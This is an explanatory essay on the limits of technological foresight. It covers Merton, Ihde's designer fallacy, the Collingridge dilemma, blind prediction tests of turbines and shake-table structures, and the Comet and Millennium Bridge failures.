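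Early X-ray workers did not know the rays were dangerous. The philosopher Don Ihde (1999), in *Technology and Prognostic Predicaments*, recounts that some early pictures needed exposures of up to 70 minutes, and that doctors used long exposures to treat acne. By 1911 there were documented cases of burns, cancers and deaths. Ihde repeats a story that almost everyone at a 1920 dinner for radiologists was missing at least one hand and couldn't cut the chicken. Ignorance explains the first injuries better than the later ones. Doctors noticed skin burns very early and knew that lead stopped the rays, but employers were slow to give technicians shields.

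Merton thought that one especially common error is to assume that what worked before will work again. Typewriters had seldom injured typists, so an office that replaced its typewriters with computers had little reason to expect injuries from a lighter, faster keyboard. Ihde blames the switch to computers for a rise in repetitive strain injuries, although doctors still dispute how much keyboards contribute to some of them, such as carpal tunnel syndrome.

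Leaded petrol is an example of what Merton called immediate interest, which means wanting the first result of an action so much that one doesn't consider the others. In 1921 Midgley, the chemist who also developed CFCs, found that a lead compound stopped car engines from knocking. Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous, and several public-health experts objected to the fuel in 1925, but its makers wanted better engines and a profitable additive. Research on lead's safety then came to depend on too few experts. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) describes how the findings of one man, the leading authority on lead in the 1930s, came to determine a mistaken limit for safe exposure.

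People who act on a basic value may not consider the consequences at all, and Merton observed that the consequences can weaken that value. Many of the internet's early builders believed in openness, and their mail servers often relayed messages from anyone to anyone. Advertisers used these servers to send junk mail, so most operators closed them to strangers, and email became less open.

Finally, a prediction can change what people do. In the 1990s programmers warned that computers storing years as two digits would fail on 1 January 2000. Companies and governments spent heavily on repairs and little went wrong, although critics think much of the work was unnecessary. Other predictions come true partly because people act on them. Genus and Stirling describe what David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, called the hedging circle. Planners who fear a shortage of electricity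 assume that demand will grow quickly, and they build enough power stations to meet it. Consumers then use more electricity because it is plentiful, and the high forecast looks correct.

Merton's list explains many failures of foresight, but it doesn't show that they were unavoidable. Only one of the five causes, ignorance, is mainly a lack of knowledge. A forecaster can check for error, look beyond immediate interests, and sometimes allow for how people will react to the forecast.

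Merton's title refers to "unanticipated" consequences, while most people now talk about "unintended" ones, and the two are easily confused. The makers of leaded petrol didn't intend to poison anybody, but other people had anticipated that they would. Parvin and Pollock argue in *Unintended by Design* (2020) that people use the phrase "unintended consequences" to dismiss important ethical and political concerns. The phrase can also make foresight look worse than it was, if somebody predicted the harm and nobody acted on the warning.

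### Ihde's designer fallacy

Some literary critics say that readers commit an "intentional fallacy" when they treat a work's meaning as whatever its author intended. Ihde thinks that people make a similar mistake about technology, which he calls the designer fallacy. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People can put any technology to many uses, depending on their circumstances.
2. A technology's effects depend on how people use it.
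3. The designer's intentions don't determine how people use it.
4. Therefore nobody can work out a technology's effects from its designer's intentions alone.

A hammer can be a paperweight, a murder weapon or a work of art. Ihde notes that the first typewriters were meant to help people with poor sight and that the telephone began as a sort of hearing aid, but offices soon used both for other purposes. His university introduced email to send memoranda, and before long people were using it for chain letters.

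The argument is convincing up to a point, but it does not establish Ihde's stronger conclusion that clear prediction of a technology's use and outcome is "difficult if not impossible". That conclusion would require forecasters to have only the designer's intentions to work from. They can also watch people try a prototype, study similar products, or ask who would gain by misusing the new product.

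Some of the surprises on Ihde's list look predictable. He takes one from Edward Tenner's *Why Things Bite Back* (1996), a book about technologies that produce the opposite of what people wanted. Over three years, automatic security systems in Philadelphia made 157,000 calls to the police, of which only 3,000 were real. The false calls took up the equivalent of 58 full-time police officers, which may have encouraged crime elsewhere. Nobody intended so many false calls, but they were foreseeable with a little arithmetic. If burglars break into one protected house in fifty each year, and each alarm goes off by mistake once a year, about 98 per cent of the calls will be false, as in Philadelphia.

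People's reactions can be fairly regular even when no individual's behaviour is predictable. Drivers whose cars use less fuel tend to drive further, because each mile costs less. *Social Control of Technological Risks* estimates that this extra driving uses up to a third of the fuel saved. A car designer who knows this can allow for the extra driving.

Ihde accepts that a technology's possible uses have limits. Optical telescopes, for example, could not by themselves have led to radio astronomy. A list of possible uses also doesn't show how common each one is, and almost all hammers are used mainly to hit nails. Similarly, the striking examples that Ihde and Tenner collected can't show how often designers are surprised. Tenner also mocked the futurist Alvin Toffler for dismissing paper copies as a primitive use of electronic machines, when computer networks had multiplied the use of paper.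 But Americans have used much less printing and writing paper since about 2000, so this example is weaker now than it was in 1996.

Ihde was especially worried about his own profession. People usually ask philosophers to judge a technology when it is already in use, as when hospitals wanted help deciding which patients should have kidney dialysis while it was new and scarce. Ihde calls this the "Hemingway role", after Ernest Hemingway, who served in a wartime ambulance corps that collected the casualties of battles other people had planned. He would like philosophers to join research teams much earlier, but they would then have to judge a technology before anyone knew how people would use it. Ihde admits that philosophers have made poor predictions too. He thinks Hubert Dreyfus, who criticised AI research for the RAND Corporation in the 1960s, in effect ruled out the chess computer that IBM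 later built.

Ihde advises philosophers in this position to avoid utopian and dystopian conclusions, investigate the first signs of harm at once, encourage several alternative technologies, and have different kinds of non-experts try a design. He also advises them to expect every technology to have some bad side effects. When the philosopher Isaac Levi assured him that sonograms would be harmless, Ihde sent him a clipping about a Japanese study in which frequent scans seemed to affect the nervous systems of fetuses. The evidence so far has favored Levi. A 2009 review for the World Health Organization concluded that ultrasound scans in pregnancy appeared to be safe. It is sensible to expect side effects, but a designer still won't know which ones to look for.

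### The Collingridge dilemma

Collingridge combined the difficulty of predicting effects with the difficulty of changing a technology that people already depend on. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) he described what he called the dilemma of control, now usually known as the Collingridge dilemma. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, restates it in steps much like these:

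1. People can try to control a technology by predicting its effects early, or by reacting to the effects as they appear.
2. Early prediction fails because nobody knows enough.
3. Late reaction fails because the technology has become too hard to change.
4. Therefore attempts to control technology fail.

Collingridge's example is the car. In 1908 people could easily have changed how they designed and used cars, but they could not have foreseen the air pollution or the lead in petrol. Later generations could see the effects, but by then cars were hard to change because so much else depended on them, which Collingridge called entrenchment.

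The conclusion, as Croy states it, is too strong, because governments have controlled many technological risks. Collingridge himself claimed only that control is difficult and quite often impossible. Croy adds that with most technologies, people know something about the effects before it is too late to act. He questions whether the electric car of 1990 counted as new, since people could forecast its effects much more accurately than anyone could have forecast those of the car in 1908.

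Collingridge thought it hopeless to rely on better predictions, so he looked for ways to make late reaction work. His answer was to prefer decisions that are cheap to correct, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and undo it quickly at little expense. This favours small units, low fixed costs and having several options available. According to Genus and Stirling, he treated long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure as warning signs, and studied them in nuclear power, the Space Shuttle, large irrigation schemes and prefabricated tower blocks. (Developers who release an AI model to a few users before everyone else are applying a similar idea.)

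Plans that are easy to correct usually cost more. Suppose a region expects to need much more electricity. It can build one large power station for £1,000 million, or ten small ones, one after another, for £130 million each. If demand grows as expected, the small stations cost £300 million more. If it doesn't, the planners can stop after three, having spent £390 million instead of £1,000 million. Leaving aside interest and running costs, the small stations are cheaper on average only if the chance that the forecast is wrong exceeds about 33 per cent.

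Croy mainly objects that people can't make this comparison without the kind of prediction that Collingridge rejects. They have to know how likely mistakes are and how serious they will be, and both are hardest to estimate when a technology is new. He also denies that it makes sense to keep as many options open as possible, since every decision closes some options and opens others, and only some options are worth having. If people really knew nothing about the future, he says, they might as well choose at random.

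Collingridge believed that people could judge a system's flexibility from the system itself, without predicting its surroundings. He was largely right, since a planner can see that a power station takes ten years to build without forecasting demand. But Croy is right that the planner also needs to know whether the flexibility is worth its price. Even so, Collingridge's approach requires much less foresight than the alternative. The planners in the example need to know whether their forecast has more than a one in three chance of being wrong, which they might learn from the record of earlier forecasts, but they don't need to know why it will be wrong. And if the correctable option costs no more and works as well, they should take it even in complete ignorance. Croy himself recommends that people develop some correctable options, without requiring every technology to be correctable.

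Collingridge saw nuclear power as an especially clear case of his dilemma, but *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts it as a success in managing risk. Engineers couldn't calculate every way a reactor might fail, so they added several layers of protection, and a few technically competent organisations ran the plants. The article reports no projected deaths from radiation at Three Mile Island, and about 35 early deaths and 4,000 projected cancer deaths from Chernobyl. It estimates that pollution from coal-fired power stations killed 13,200 people in the United States in 2010. The article concedes that a few decades may be too short a time to judge the risk of rare disasters. A good safety record also doesn't answer Collingridge's complaint about inflexibility, because a large reactor that turns out to be unnecessary is still an expensive mistake.

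### When correction comes too late

Correcting mistakes works badly if harm takes a long time to appear. Suppose a product makes people ill 20 years after they buy it, and sales grow by 10 per cent a year, all to new customers. By the time the first buyers fall ill, about 57 times as many people will have bought the product as in its first year. Withdrawing it then won't help most of them. *Social Control of Technological Risks* makes a similar point about pollution. Regulators have often let it build up and cleaned it up later, which works only if the pollution does no sudden or irreversible damage in the meantime.

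CFCs are a particularly difficult case for Collingridge, because the decision to use them was harder to correct than it might have looked. Manufacturers could replace the gas in a spray can fairly quickly, but CFC-12, one of the most common CFCs, stays in the atmosphere for about a century on average, so roughly half of what is there when emissions stop will remain 70 years later. Governments agreed to limit CFCs in 1987, and scientists do not expect the Antarctic ozone layer to recover until around the 2060s. People may therefore find out how hard a decision is to correct only when they try to correct it.

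Midgley's team could have foreseen part of the problem without knowing any ozone chemistry. They knew the gases were unusually stable, since that was one of their attractions. They could have inferred that any gas that leaked would last a long time, even if they had no reason to think it would do harm. Persistence is often easier to predict than harm, and it is a good reason to test a substance more thoroughly before releasing a lot of it.

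Even when people know about the harm in time, they may not act. Scientists had understood the basic mechanism of climate change for more than a century when the UCLA article appeared, and had confirmed that the change could be large two or three decades before governments took up the issue. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021, a hundred years after Midgley's discovery and 96 years after public-health experts objected. Genus and Stirling point out that Collingridge knew about some of the obstacles to acting, including experts who defend established technologies and competition between firms. But he didn't explain how to decide who counts as affected by a technology, or how those people could gain enough influence to change it.

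## Blind tests of engineers' predictions

Most of these failures came from how people used a technology, or from effects far outside it. Engineers' predictions of how a technology will function are easier to check, because somebody can build it and measure it.

The organisers of a blind test usually build an object, such as a turbine or a small structure, and test it in a laboratory. They publish its geometry and materials and the wind, current or shaking that acts on it, but keep the measured results to themselves. Teams calculate what should happen and submit their predictions by a deadline, after which the organisers reveal the measurements. (AI developers can make a similar commitment by forecasting the result of a training run before they start it.)

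A successful blind prediction is much stronger evidence for a model than agreement with results its makers already knew. Most engineering models contain numbers that the modeller can adjust, and a polynomial with five adjustable coefficients can pass exactly through any five measurements, whether or not it would predict a sixth correctly. Modellers can also bias their results unintentionally, without adjusting anything. They tend to search for mistakes until they find one when a calculation disagrees with the known result, but stop looking when it agrees, so any mistake that happens to improve the fit goes uncorrected. A blind test prevents this because the modellers don't know the result while they are checking their work.

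### A wind turbine in a NASA wind tunnel

In 2000 the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) put a wind turbine with a 10-metre rotor into a wind tunnel at NASA's Ames Research Center. The tunnel's test section measured 24.4 by 36.6 metres. NREL had tested the turbine outdoors for more than ten years, but the wind never held steady long enough for researchers to link a particular force on the blade to a particular wind. In the tunnel, the wind speed stayed within about 0.25 per cent of its nominal value, and pressure readings taken a week apart were almost identical.

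*NREL Unsteady Aerodynamics Experiment in the NASA-Ames Wind Tunnel* (Simms, Schreck and colleagues, 2001) describes the blind test that followed. Thirty experts from 18 organisations used 19 modelling tools to predict 20 cases with different wind speeds and angles. The simplest tools, called performance codes, divide the blade into short sections and work out the force on each from tables of lift and drag. Aeroelastic codes also calculate how the structure bends and vibrates, and wake codes model the swirling air the blades leave behind. Computational fluid dynamics (CFD) codes solve the equations of fluid motion around the rotor.

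In the easiest case, the turbine faced straight into a steady wind of 7 metres per second. At that speed the air flows smoothly over the whole blade, instead of breaking away and reducing the lift as it does in a stall. Even so, predicted power ranged from 25 to 175 per cent of the measured value, and the predicted force bending the blades ranged from 85 to 150 per cent. At 20 metres per second, with most of the blade in stall, predicted power ranged from 30 to 250 per cent (the report's summary puts the upper figure for stalled conditions at 275). The participants found it hard to blame the measurements, because they often lay near the average of the predictions.

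All the participants had the same detailed description of the turbine, which included several sets of lift and drag measurements for the blade's cross-section, all made in two-dimensional flow. Each modeller had to choose among them and then adjust the figures for a rotating blade, where the air also moves along the blade. NREL left these choices open on purpose, because designers face them too. The participants thought that different choices probably explained why their predictions disagreed at low wind speeds, although Simms and colleagues did not trace the causes for each code.

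Some predictions were accurate partly by luck. Modellers sometimes overestimated the forces on the inner part of the blade and underestimated those on the outer part, so the errors cancelled and the total was right. A designer who used those figures would have put the blade's material in the wrong places.

One CFD code did consistently well, even in deep stall, and got the forces right along the whole blade, which is hard to do by luck. But it took days of computer time to run a single case and could handle only the simplest ones. Its modeller also admitted that he or she had had poor results with some other blade sections.

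Wind turbines worked in 2001 despite these prediction errors because designers used safety factors and accepted parts that were heavier than necessary. Some also avoided the hardest prediction. Older turbines often relied on stall to limit their power in strong winds, but one European participant said the industry there had been moving to blades that turn to shed the wind, because the loads on a stalling turbine were so difficult to predict. Drexler says that engineers, unlike scientists, are free to avoid hard predictions in this way.

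### The Trondheim tests

Researchers at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology in Trondheim began a series of blind tests in 2011, using model turbines with rotors about a metre across or smaller. They made the problem harder with almost every test (Bartl and Sætran, 2017, *Blind test comparison of the performance and wake flow*; Mühle, Schottler and colleagues, 2018, *Blind test comparison on the wake behind a yawed wind turbine*).

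The 2011 test had a single turbine. Eight groups submitted 11 sets of predictions, which varied widely for the turbine's performance and by several orders of magnitude for the turbulence behind it. In 2012 the organisers put a second turbine directly behind the first. In 2013 they moved the second turbine sideways so that the first turbine's wake covered only about half of its rotor, which Sætran, Krogstad and Adaramola call common in wind farms. In 2015 they changed the turbulence of the incoming wind. Most of the five groups that year predicted the front turbine's performance fairly well, but the predictions for the rear turbine were much more scattered.

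In the fifth test, in 2017, the front turbine faced 30 degrees away from the wind. Wind farm operators are interested in angling turbines this way because it can steer a wake away from the turbines behind. *A blind test on wind turbine wake modelling* (Chondromatidis, Pappa and colleagues, 2025) reports that the power predictions varied by ±19 per cent for a single angled turbine and ±49 per cent for a turbine partly in another's wake. The measurements were uncertain by only about 3 per cent.

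The rear turbine is harder to predict partly because the modeller also has to predict the wind that reaches it. The power available in wind rises with the cube of its speed, so overestimating the speed in the wake by 14 per cent means overestimating the power by about 48 per cent. Errors of this size matter commercially. Mühle and colleagues cite a finding that a turbine directly behind another at sea can produce up to 35 per cent less power, and a 49 per cent error in predicting the remaining output would be nearly as large as that loss.

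The modellers did improve at predicting turbulence, which they got about right by 2017 even for the angled turbine. But some of the apparent progress may be because only four groups entered in 2017, all using simulations that need a lot of computing power and calculate the larger swirls of air directly. Having fewer predictions would also make the later ones look closer together, since 11 predictions span on average a range about one and a half times as wide as four equally accurate ones.

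Chondromatidis and colleagues also report the first results of a new test with two turbines in line. Only its second phase is blind. In the first phase, the organisers published the measurements, so the five institutions that had contributed by the time of the paper could look at them. Agreement is therefore weak evidence of accuracy, but disagreement is still informative, and the teams often disagreed with the measurements. When the rear turbine's rotor speed varied, one team came close to the measured power but predicted a rise where it fell. Two others predicted the fall but badly misjudged its size, and a fourth team's curve did not match the measured one at all. For the second phase, in which the front turbine adjusts each blade separately to alter its wake, the organisers published the specification and withheld the results.

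### The tidal turbine benchmark

Wind turbine models also work for turbines in water if the fluid properties are changed. *Tidal Turbine Benchmarking Project* (Wilden, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports a blind test of a 1.6-metre rotor. The organisers towed the rotor through a tank at 1 metre per second, both in still water and behind a grid that made the flow turbulent. Twelve groups submitted 26 sets of predictions.

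The median prediction was close to the measurement throughout. The middle 60 per cent of predictions fell within 5 per cent of the measurement for thrust, the force pushing the rotor backwards, and between 11 per cent too low and 7 per cent too high for power. These figures aren't comparable with the NREL result of 2001, which looks far worse, because the NREL ranges include every entry, while these leave out the highest and lowest fifths. The teams had also corrected these predictions for "user errors", such as entering the wrong fluid properties or misunderstanding the flow conditions.

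The table shows how much these corrections mattered, using the standard deviation of the power predictions in still water as a percentage of the median prediction. Blade element momentum methods treat each blade as a series of short, separate sections, an idea that goes back to 1878. Actuator line methods replace each blade with a line of forces inside a simulated flow, and blade-resolved methods simulate the water around the blade's full shape.

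| Method | Fully blind | After correcting user errors |
|---|---|---|
| All entries | 15.5% | 6.9% |
| Blade element momentum | 5.2% | 5.0% |
| Actuator line | 10.5% | 1.6% |
| Blade-resolved | 15.6% | 3.9% |

(The figure for each method measures scatter around that method's own median, so a small one means that the entries agreed with each other, not that they were right.)

Wilden and colleagues reasonably concentrate on the corrected predictions, because they wanted to test the models, and a user typing in the wrong density isn't evidence about a model. But the fully blind column is a better measure of how well designers predict, because a designer with no measurements to compare against may never notice such a mistake. The simplest methods were also the least prone to user errors, so a more realistic simulation doesn't necessarily give a more reliable prediction.

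Predictions seem to have improved since 2001. If errors are roughly normal, the range of 150 percentage points across the 19 NREL predictions implies a standard deviation of about 40 points, compared with about 16 for the blind tidal entries. But some of the difference arises because the organisers of the tidal test supplied lift and drag figures and used the same cross-section along the whole blade, to remove many of the choices on which the NREL participants had differed.

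In both tests, the middle of the predictions was more accurate than most individual ones. Blade element methods tended to underestimate the tidal turbine's power and blade-resolved methods to overestimate it slightly, so the errors partly cancelled. A designer who has several independent models may therefore do well to average them. But averaging doesn't help with errors that all the models share. For example, every method's predictions were too low near the tip of the tidal blade. The organisers think this was because the teams had modelled the blades as rigid, while the real ones twisted under load.

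### Predicting a distribution instead of one outcome

An earthquake can set a heavy, free-standing block rocking from edge to edge, and a tiny change in friction or shape can alter all of its later motion. Rocking can protect a building or bridge, because the structure lifts instead of passing the earthquake's full force to its columns and foundations. But engineers have avoided using rocking in design, largely because they thought the motion was unpredictable.

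Vassiliou, Broccardo and colleagues argue in *Blind Prediction Contest on the Shake Table Tests* (2021) that the doubters had set too strict a test. Nobody knows which earthquake will strike a given bridge, so predicting its exact response to one recorded earthquake would be of limited use. A designer needs to know how often the bridge will move too far across the range of earthquakes it might face. That requires predicting the distribution of responses, which can be possible even when no single response is predictable.

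Suppose earthquake A moves a structure by 60 millimetres and earthquake B moves it by 20, but a model predicts the reverse. Both predictions are wrong by 40 millimetres, yet the model is right that half of the earthquakes move the structure by 20 millimetres and half by 60. Sensitivity to small differences can cause such swaps without changing how common each outcome is. A sample of 100 earthquakes also limits how much chance can distort the proportions. If half of all possible earthquakes would move the structure more than 40 millimetres, the share in a random sample of 100 will usually be between 45% and 55%. But if a model underestimates nearly every response, the errors don't cancel, and its predicted distribution will be wrong too.

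An earlier experiment supported this idea. Bachmann and colleagues shook a simple rocking structure 600 times and simulated each trial with a model that the engineer George Housner had published in 1963. The model failed to reproduce individual responses but passed a test of whether it reproduced their statistics.

The structure in the 2021 contest was harder to predict because it could wobble in three dimensions. It was an aluminium slab resting on four loose steel columns, each a metre high. The organisers generated two sets of 100 artificial ground motions and applied them all with a shake table. One set resembled the 1940 El Centro earthquake in California, and the other resembled the 1999 Chi-Chi earthquake in Taiwan. Thirteen teams then had to predict the distribution of the slab's greatest displacement for each set.

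The organisers scored the teams by the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. For each displacement x, they compared the share of motions that moved the slab by less than x with the share the team had predicted. The largest gap was the team's score, which could range from 0 (perfect) to 1. For comparison, two independent samples of 100 from the same distribution would differ by about 0.12 on average.

The winning team averaged 0.19 over the two sets, the middle-ranked team 0.48 and the last team 0.99. In *3D rocking motion* (Vassiliou, Broccardo and colleagues, 2021), the organisers also scored the teams again on how well they predicted the median displacement. The winner was wrong by 9 per cent on average and the runner-up by 24 per cent, while three teams were wrong by between 94 and 129 per cent. Another team's model predicted that the slab would fall over in a typical Chi-Chi motion.

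Vassiliou and colleagues conclude that the response is predictable as a distribution. The winning entry supports this, since its model came fairly close without its builders having seen the results. But a designer has to choose a model before any test, and it isn't clear how. The team with the best score on the El Centro set came eleventh on the Chi-Chi set, and the correlation between the two rankings was only about 0.35. The type of software didn't reliably indicate accuracy either. Finite element models, which divide a structure into small connected pieces, came first and last, while discrete element models, which treat it as separate bodies in contact, came second and third.

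The organisers could explain some of the results afterwards. *Shake table testing of a rocking podium* (Vassiliou, Broccardo and colleagues, 2021) notes that teams did better if they left out Rayleigh damping, a common formula for the energy a structure loses as it moves. One weak entry had treated the two horizontal directions as independent, which engineers already knew would underestimate the motion. Another left out all energy loss, including the energy the columns lost by scraping against their restraints, and so consistently overestimated how far the slab would move. The organisers call that model conservative but inaccurate. A designer could still use it safely, though the structure would be more expensive, whereas the models that underestimated the motion could have led to a collapse.

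### Whole buildings and their parts

In December 2020 researchers in Japan shook a full-size steel hospital at E-Defense, a large earthquake-testing facility. The hospital consisted of two connected buildings, one fixed to its foundation and the other resting on isolators, which let the ground move underneath. *2020 Blind Prediction Competition for Integrated Complex Structural and Nonstructural Assessment* (Kurata, Gipson and colleagues, 2022) reports that the best teams predicted the overall response well, including the sideways movement between floors and the acceleration of the roof, which several predicted almost exactly. They did much worse on individual parts, such as how far the base of a column would rotate, although the organisers had given them results from separate tests of the main components.

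The same pattern appeared with the hospital's equipment. In a second round, when the teams already had some of the recorded data, the winning team correctly judged how badly incubators and dialysis machines would fare, but was less accurate about how they moved from moment to moment.

Totals are often easier to predict than parts, because errors in the parts can cancel. If a total is the sum of ten equal parts, and each part's prediction has an independent error of 20 per cent, the error in the total will be only about 6 per cent. The NREL modellers benefited from this when their mistakes along the blade offset each other. But structures tend to fail at one overloaded joint or cracked weld, and a good prediction of the whole structure's movement may not show which one.

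The hospital results are also probably better than most engineers would achieve. Eighty-one teams registered for the first round, but only 18 submitted predictions for the structure, and the published graphs show only the most accurate.

### Conditions that the organisers supply

Blind tests check only whether engineers can predict how a thing behaves under known conditions, because the organisers tell the contestants what the conditions were. The teams in the rocking contest were given the recorded motion of the shaking table and the dimensions of the structure as built. The designer of a real bridge has only drawings and a rough idea of future earthquakes. Simms and colleagues say that their participants probably knew about as much as they would about a typical turbine already in operation, and significantly more than about a proposed prototype.

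Flow conditions are hard to get right even in a laboratory. The organisers of the tidal test first gave the speed of the turbulent flow as 0.921 metres per second, then revised it to 0.899 after the exercise had begun. They could allow for the change when they compared the results, but a designer who made the same error in the flow speed of a real channel would overestimate a turbine's power by about 7 per cent, which is as large as the typical scatter among the corrected predictions. In a real channel the flow also changes with the tides, waves and weather.

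In other respects, blind tests may understate how accurately engineers predict. Organisers like to choose difficult cases, and contestants have usually never seen the object tested. A manufacturer that has already built twenty similar turbines can check its models against all of them before designing the next. For ordinary products, the error is therefore likely to be much smaller than in the NREL figures.

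The tests are also short. NREL's recordings typically lasted about 30 seconds, while wind turbine owners expect their machines to run for twenty years or more. No contestant has had to predict how a blade would age in salt air, or whether a mechanic would skip an inspection.

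## Investigated failures and field data on use

When a product fails in service, investigators can compare what its designers predicted with what happened.

### Petroski on design as hypothesis

Henry Petroski, a professor of civil engineering at Duke University, thought that engineers learn more from these comparisons than from their successes. Theories About Engineering's *Interrelationship of Success and Failure in Mechanical and Structural Engineering Design* explains that his first book, *To Engineer Is Human* (1985), treats a design as the hypothesis that no force the structure ever meets will overload its weakest part. A single collapse refutes this hypothesis. A bridge that stands for fifty years is consistent with it but doesn't prove it, because the load that would bring the bridge down may not have arrived yet.

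Northwestern Engineering (2012) reports a lecture in which Petroski asked his audience to imagine that the *Titanic* had missed the iceberg. Every safe crossing would then have seemed to confirm that the ship was unsinkable.

Petroski is right that success never proves a design safe, but it is some evidence of safety. If a ship had a 5 per cent chance of sinking on each crossing, it would have less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving a hundred crossings. A hundred safe crossings are therefore good evidence that the risk is below about 3 per cent per crossing. They can't show that the risk is below one in a thousand, and even that would be far too high for a passenger ship.

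This reasoning also assumes that the risk stays the same from one crossing to the next, but metal fatigue makes the risk grow with use. A load much too small to break a part can open a tiny crack if it is repeated thousands of times. In an aircraft, the crack then grows with each safe flight until the part suddenly breaks.

A failure shows that at least one of the assumptions behind a design was wrong, and investigators have to find out which. They look at assumptions such as those about the material, the loads, the workmanship and the users.

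### The Comet's fatigue tests

In May 1952 the de Havilland Comet became the first jet airliner to carry passengers. For its jet engines to be economical, it had to cruise above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners of the time, so its cabin had to hold about 50 per cent more pressure than usual. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955) records that de Havilland exceeded the requirements for cabin strength. The rules required a cabin designed for twice its working pressure and tested to one and a third times its working pressure. De Havilland designed the cabin for two and a half times its working pressure and tested it to twice.

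The company tested to twice the working pressure because it believed, as did the Air Registration Board and other experts, that a cabin that survived such a test undamaged would never fail from fatigue in service. Until about mid-1952, nobody involved realised that pressure cabins might need fatigue tests of their own.

When the authorities began drafting rules for such tests, de Havilland reused the front cabin section from its earlier pressure tests. Engineers repeatedly raised it to working pressure and released the pressure until the skin cracked at the corner of a window, after about 18,000 cycles. The Comet was meant to last 10,000 flights, and none had yet made more than about 800, so the margin looked ample.

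On 10 January 1954 a Comet airliner broke up near Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The airline grounded its Comets, and engineers modified them to deal with "every possibility that imagination has suggested". Those possibilities did not include fatigue of the cabin. Flights resumed on 23 March. Sixteen days later another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21.

Investigators then put a third Comet in a tank of water and repeatedly pumped more water into the cabin to imitate flights. The cabin burst at the corner of a window.

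| Cabin | Pressurisations before failure |
|---|---|
| De Havilland's test section | about 18,000 |
| Comet in the water tank | 3,060 |
| Comet lost near Elba | 1,290 |
| Comet lost near Naples | 900 |

The court concluded that fatigue had destroyed the Elba aircraft. The Naples wreckage lay too deep to recover, and the minister told Parliament that the court could give no definite answer about that crash, although the same explanation fitted it (Hansard, 1955).

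De Havilland's test section lasted so long because it had been overloaded earlier. Stress concentrates at the corners of squarish windows, and strain gauges later showed it was much higher there than the company had believed. At twice the working pressure, the metal at the corners stretched permanently. When the pressure came off, the surrounding metal, which had not stretched permanently, squeezed the corners. In later cycles the pressure had to overcome this squeeze before it could pull the corners apart, so cracks took much longer to form. The US aviation regulator's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* calls this cold-working. No production Comet had been cold-worked in this way, and the regulator puts their real fatigue life at around 1,000 flights.

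Chance variation between aircraft is unlikely, on its own, to explain why the test section lasted so long. Aircraft built to the same drawings do vary, and the court's experts said that at high stress the longest-lived could survive at least nine times as many cycles as the shortest-lived. The tank aircraft and the two lost ones fall well within that range, but the test section lasted twenty times as long as the Naples aircraft.

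The variation also matters when interpreting a single test. Suppose de Havilland had tested an unused cabin in 1953 and it had lasted 3,060 cycles. An engineer who allowed for a ninefold variation would have divided 3,060 by nine and got 340 flights, fewer than some Comets had already made. Anyone who took 3,060 as the expected life of every Comet would have kept flying them, and the crashes could still have happened.

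The court did not blame de Havilland for trusting the pressure test, given what engineers knew at the time. A British rule of 1956 required fatigue tests to use a complete cabin that nobody had previously used for strength tests. (AI developers have a similar problem when the cases they test a model on don't represent real use.)

### The Millennium Bridge

Unlike the Comet's passengers, the people crossing London's Millennium Bridge helped to make it sway. This slender suspension footbridge over the Thames opened on 10 June 2000, with up to 2,000 people on it at a time. It swayed from side to side so much that some of them had to hold on to the balustrades, and the owners closed it two days later. Two engineers from Arup, which designed the bridge, point out in Ingenia's *Stabilising the London Millennium Bridge* that its vertical movement was just as they had predicted.

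People walking on a swaying deck adjust their steps to keep their balance, and in doing so they push the deck sideways. Arup invited crowds back on to the closed bridge and measured these pushes. On average, each person pushed in the direction the deck was already moving, with a force proportional to its speed:

F = kV

where V is the sideways speed of the deck and k is a constant. Ordinary damping, such as friction in the joints, also produces a force proportional to speed, but in the opposite direction. Each walker therefore cancels a little of the bridge's damping. When enough people are walking to cancel all of it, any small sway will grow.

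Dallard, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2001), in *The London Millennium Footbridge*, published Arup's research. Low and Burnton, in *Footbridge Design for Synchronous Lateral Excitation*, give the formula for the critical number of walkers in this form:

N = 4πcfM / (μk)

Here f is the frequency of the sway in cycles per second, and M is the modal mass, the mass that effectively takes part in the sway. The damping, c, is a fraction of the smallest amount that would prevent the bridge from swinging back and forth. The top line is the bridge's total damping coefficient. The factor μ allows for the smaller contribution of people near the ends of a span, where the deck moves less. It is 0.5 for a span that sways in a simple curve. Low and Burnton suggest 300 newtons per metre per second for k.

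For a calculation, M can be 113,000 kilograms and f about 1.035 cycles per second, which are values that researchers have used for the bridge and which fit its north span. If the damping is 1 per cent of critical:

N = (4π × 0.01 × 1.035 × 113,000) / (0.5 × 300) ≈ 98

At 2 per cent damping, the answer doubles to about 196. Newland's *Vibration of the London Millennium Footbridge* gives the bridge's original damping as typically 1 per cent or less. It also describes a test in which Arup gradually added walkers to the north span, which could hold perhaps 700. The sway increased only slightly until 166 people were walking, then grew so violently that Arup had to stop the test.

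The formula therefore gives the right order of magnitude, but at 1 per cent damping its answer is about 40 per cent too low. That may be partly because a crowd above the critical number doesn't always set the bridge swaying at once. Low and Burnton say that something else, such as wind, may have to start the movement. The comparison is a weak test of the formula, because Arup worked out k from tests on the same bridge.

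A trial with 100 people would probably have found nothing wrong with the north span. This is an extreme case of Petroski's point about success, because there was almost no warning before the crowd reached the critical number. Arup fitted 37 viscous dampers and more than 50 tuned masses to absorb vibration, aiming for 15 to 20 per cent damping. At 15 per cent, the formula gives a limit of about 1,470 people for the north span, twice as many as it can hold. In January 2002, 2,000 people tested the repair by walking across the whole bridge, and it typically moved less than a sixth of the agreed limit.

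Arup first blamed the sway on people walking in step on a moving deck, as Bridge Design & Engineering's *Engineers pinpoint cause of Millennium Bridge sway* (2000) reported that month. On this account, a few people happen to step together and the deck moves slightly. Others then find it more comfortable to walk in time with the deck, which makes it move more. The bridge became a standard example of how independent individuals can fall into a common rhythm.

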